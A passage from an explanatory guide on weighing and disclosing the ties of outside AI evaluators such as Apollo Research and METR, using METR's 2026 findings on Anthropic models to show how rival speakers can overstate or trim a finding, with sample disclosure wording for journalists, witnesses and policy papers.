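In September 2026, for example, Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* that outside testing needs evaluators embedded in AI companies, and mentioned that it had been taking steps to become one. This gave Apollo an interest in the conclusion it reached, so its endorsement alone should persuade nobody. But Apollo also argued that a test of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Readers can check that against other accounts of the incident without relying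 on Apollo. Apollo's later disclosure of its limited access at OpenAI deserves more credit than its endorsement of embedded evaluators, because the disclosure makes Apollo's own work look less authoritative.

METR opened its summary of its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2 (METR, 2026) with a "Note on independence", a good example of unprompted disclosure. In it, METR explains that it worked unpaid and drafted the text, and that Anthropic could then review and edit the draft before METR signed off. Readers therefore know that Anthropic may have worded parts of the summary, even if the finding is METR's.

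### Two speakers cite METR

Suppose a supporter of regulation tells a committee, "Independent experts have found that AI is doubling the speed of AI development." An opponent replies, "The same experts agree that the risk of catastrophe is low." Both draw on work that METR published on November 5, 2026. The table applies the five questions to each finding.

| Question | Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast | Risk from the models of July 15 was low |
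|---|---|---|
| Which way do METR's ties push? | Worry about AI favours a high figure; ties to Anthropic could push either way. | Worry about AI pushes against it; ties to Anthropic favour it. |
| Does the finding go against them? | Not clearly, since Anthropic broadly agreed. | It goes against the worry but not the ties to Anthropic. |
| Is the evidence open? | The benchmark analysis is; most of the most informative evidence is not. | Only partly, since METR also used private data. |
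| Has anyone without the tie repeated it? | No | No |
| What did METR disclose? | Redactions and one evaluator's job talks | Anthropic's redaction rights |

The supporter has overstated the finding. METR's estimate was very uncertain and covered only tasks with clear criteria for success. METR studied Anthropic, not the whole industry, and its view that AI caused most of the speed-up is a judgment that outsiders can't check. Kalkar and colleagues propose applying a finding only to the system and conditions that the evaluator examined, and the supporter would do well to follow that rule.

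The opponent has left out the date and METR's caveat that the July models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A low risk in July gives a committee little evidence about models that Anthropic finished afterwards.

The opponent might instead cite METR's November 9 summary on Mythos 5.2, but it rests on older and more limited evidence than the November 5 assessment. In the summary, METR thought that the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development, though it was uncertain. That view was based on what METR had observed by September 23, with ordinary access to the model and some information from Anthropic. The November 5 assessment used much more internal information, and METR itself directs readers to it.

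Each speaker may also be tempted to change their opinion of METR to suit the finding. An opponent who believes that METR exaggerates danger has good reason to trust its statement that risk was low, because it goes against the supposed bias. But that opponent can't also dismiss METR's criticisms of Anthropic on the grounds that METR is friendly to the company. Someone who thinks METR is too close to Anthropic should take those criticisms especially seriously and be more doubtful when METR agrees that risk is low. Either view is reasonable if held consistently.

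Neither finding is enough to decide whether to regulate. Faster progress supports regulation only if it makes AI more dangerous or leaves too little time to respond, and low current risk is a reason to wait only if lawmakers could act quickly once the risk rose.

### How to word a disclosure

A useful disclosure tells readers what the tie is, how large it is if anyone knows, and what they can't check. It should appear beside the finding, since many people will never reach a footnote. A journalist with room for one sentence might write:

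METR is a nonprofit that takes no money from AI companies but uses their models for free. It relied partly on Anthropic data that the company would not let it publish.

A witness before a legislature should also cover their own interests. US House committees already require private witnesses to disclose certain government grants and contracts, but a donation from an AI investor can matter just as much. A witness from an invented policy group might say:

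> A foundation that owns Anthropic shares provides 30% of my employer's budget. I own no shares in any AI company. I have not seen the redacted evidence behind the METR estimate I am about to cite.

A policy paper has space for the limits of the finding as well as the ties:

METR's estimate covers tasks with clear success criteria at one company. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, one of the evaluators was discussing a job at Anthropic, and no outsider has repeated the analysis.

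Calling an evaluator "independent" can be enough to win an argument, since 56% of Americans in a survey that Kalkar and colleagues cite would entrust the design of AI rules to "independent subject matter experts". Bak-Coleman objects that an organisation cannot simply declare itself independent. "Outside evaluator" is often the better phrase, because readers can verify that METR is not part of Anthropic, whereas its independence is in dispute.

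Bass's sentence "The evaluator is on Anthropic's payroll" suggests that Anthropic pays METR and can stop paying if it dislikes a report, but no public record shows either. An accurate version would be "Some of METR's donors have invested in Anthropic, but METR does not publish how much they gave." Readers of that version would know which figure to ask METR for.
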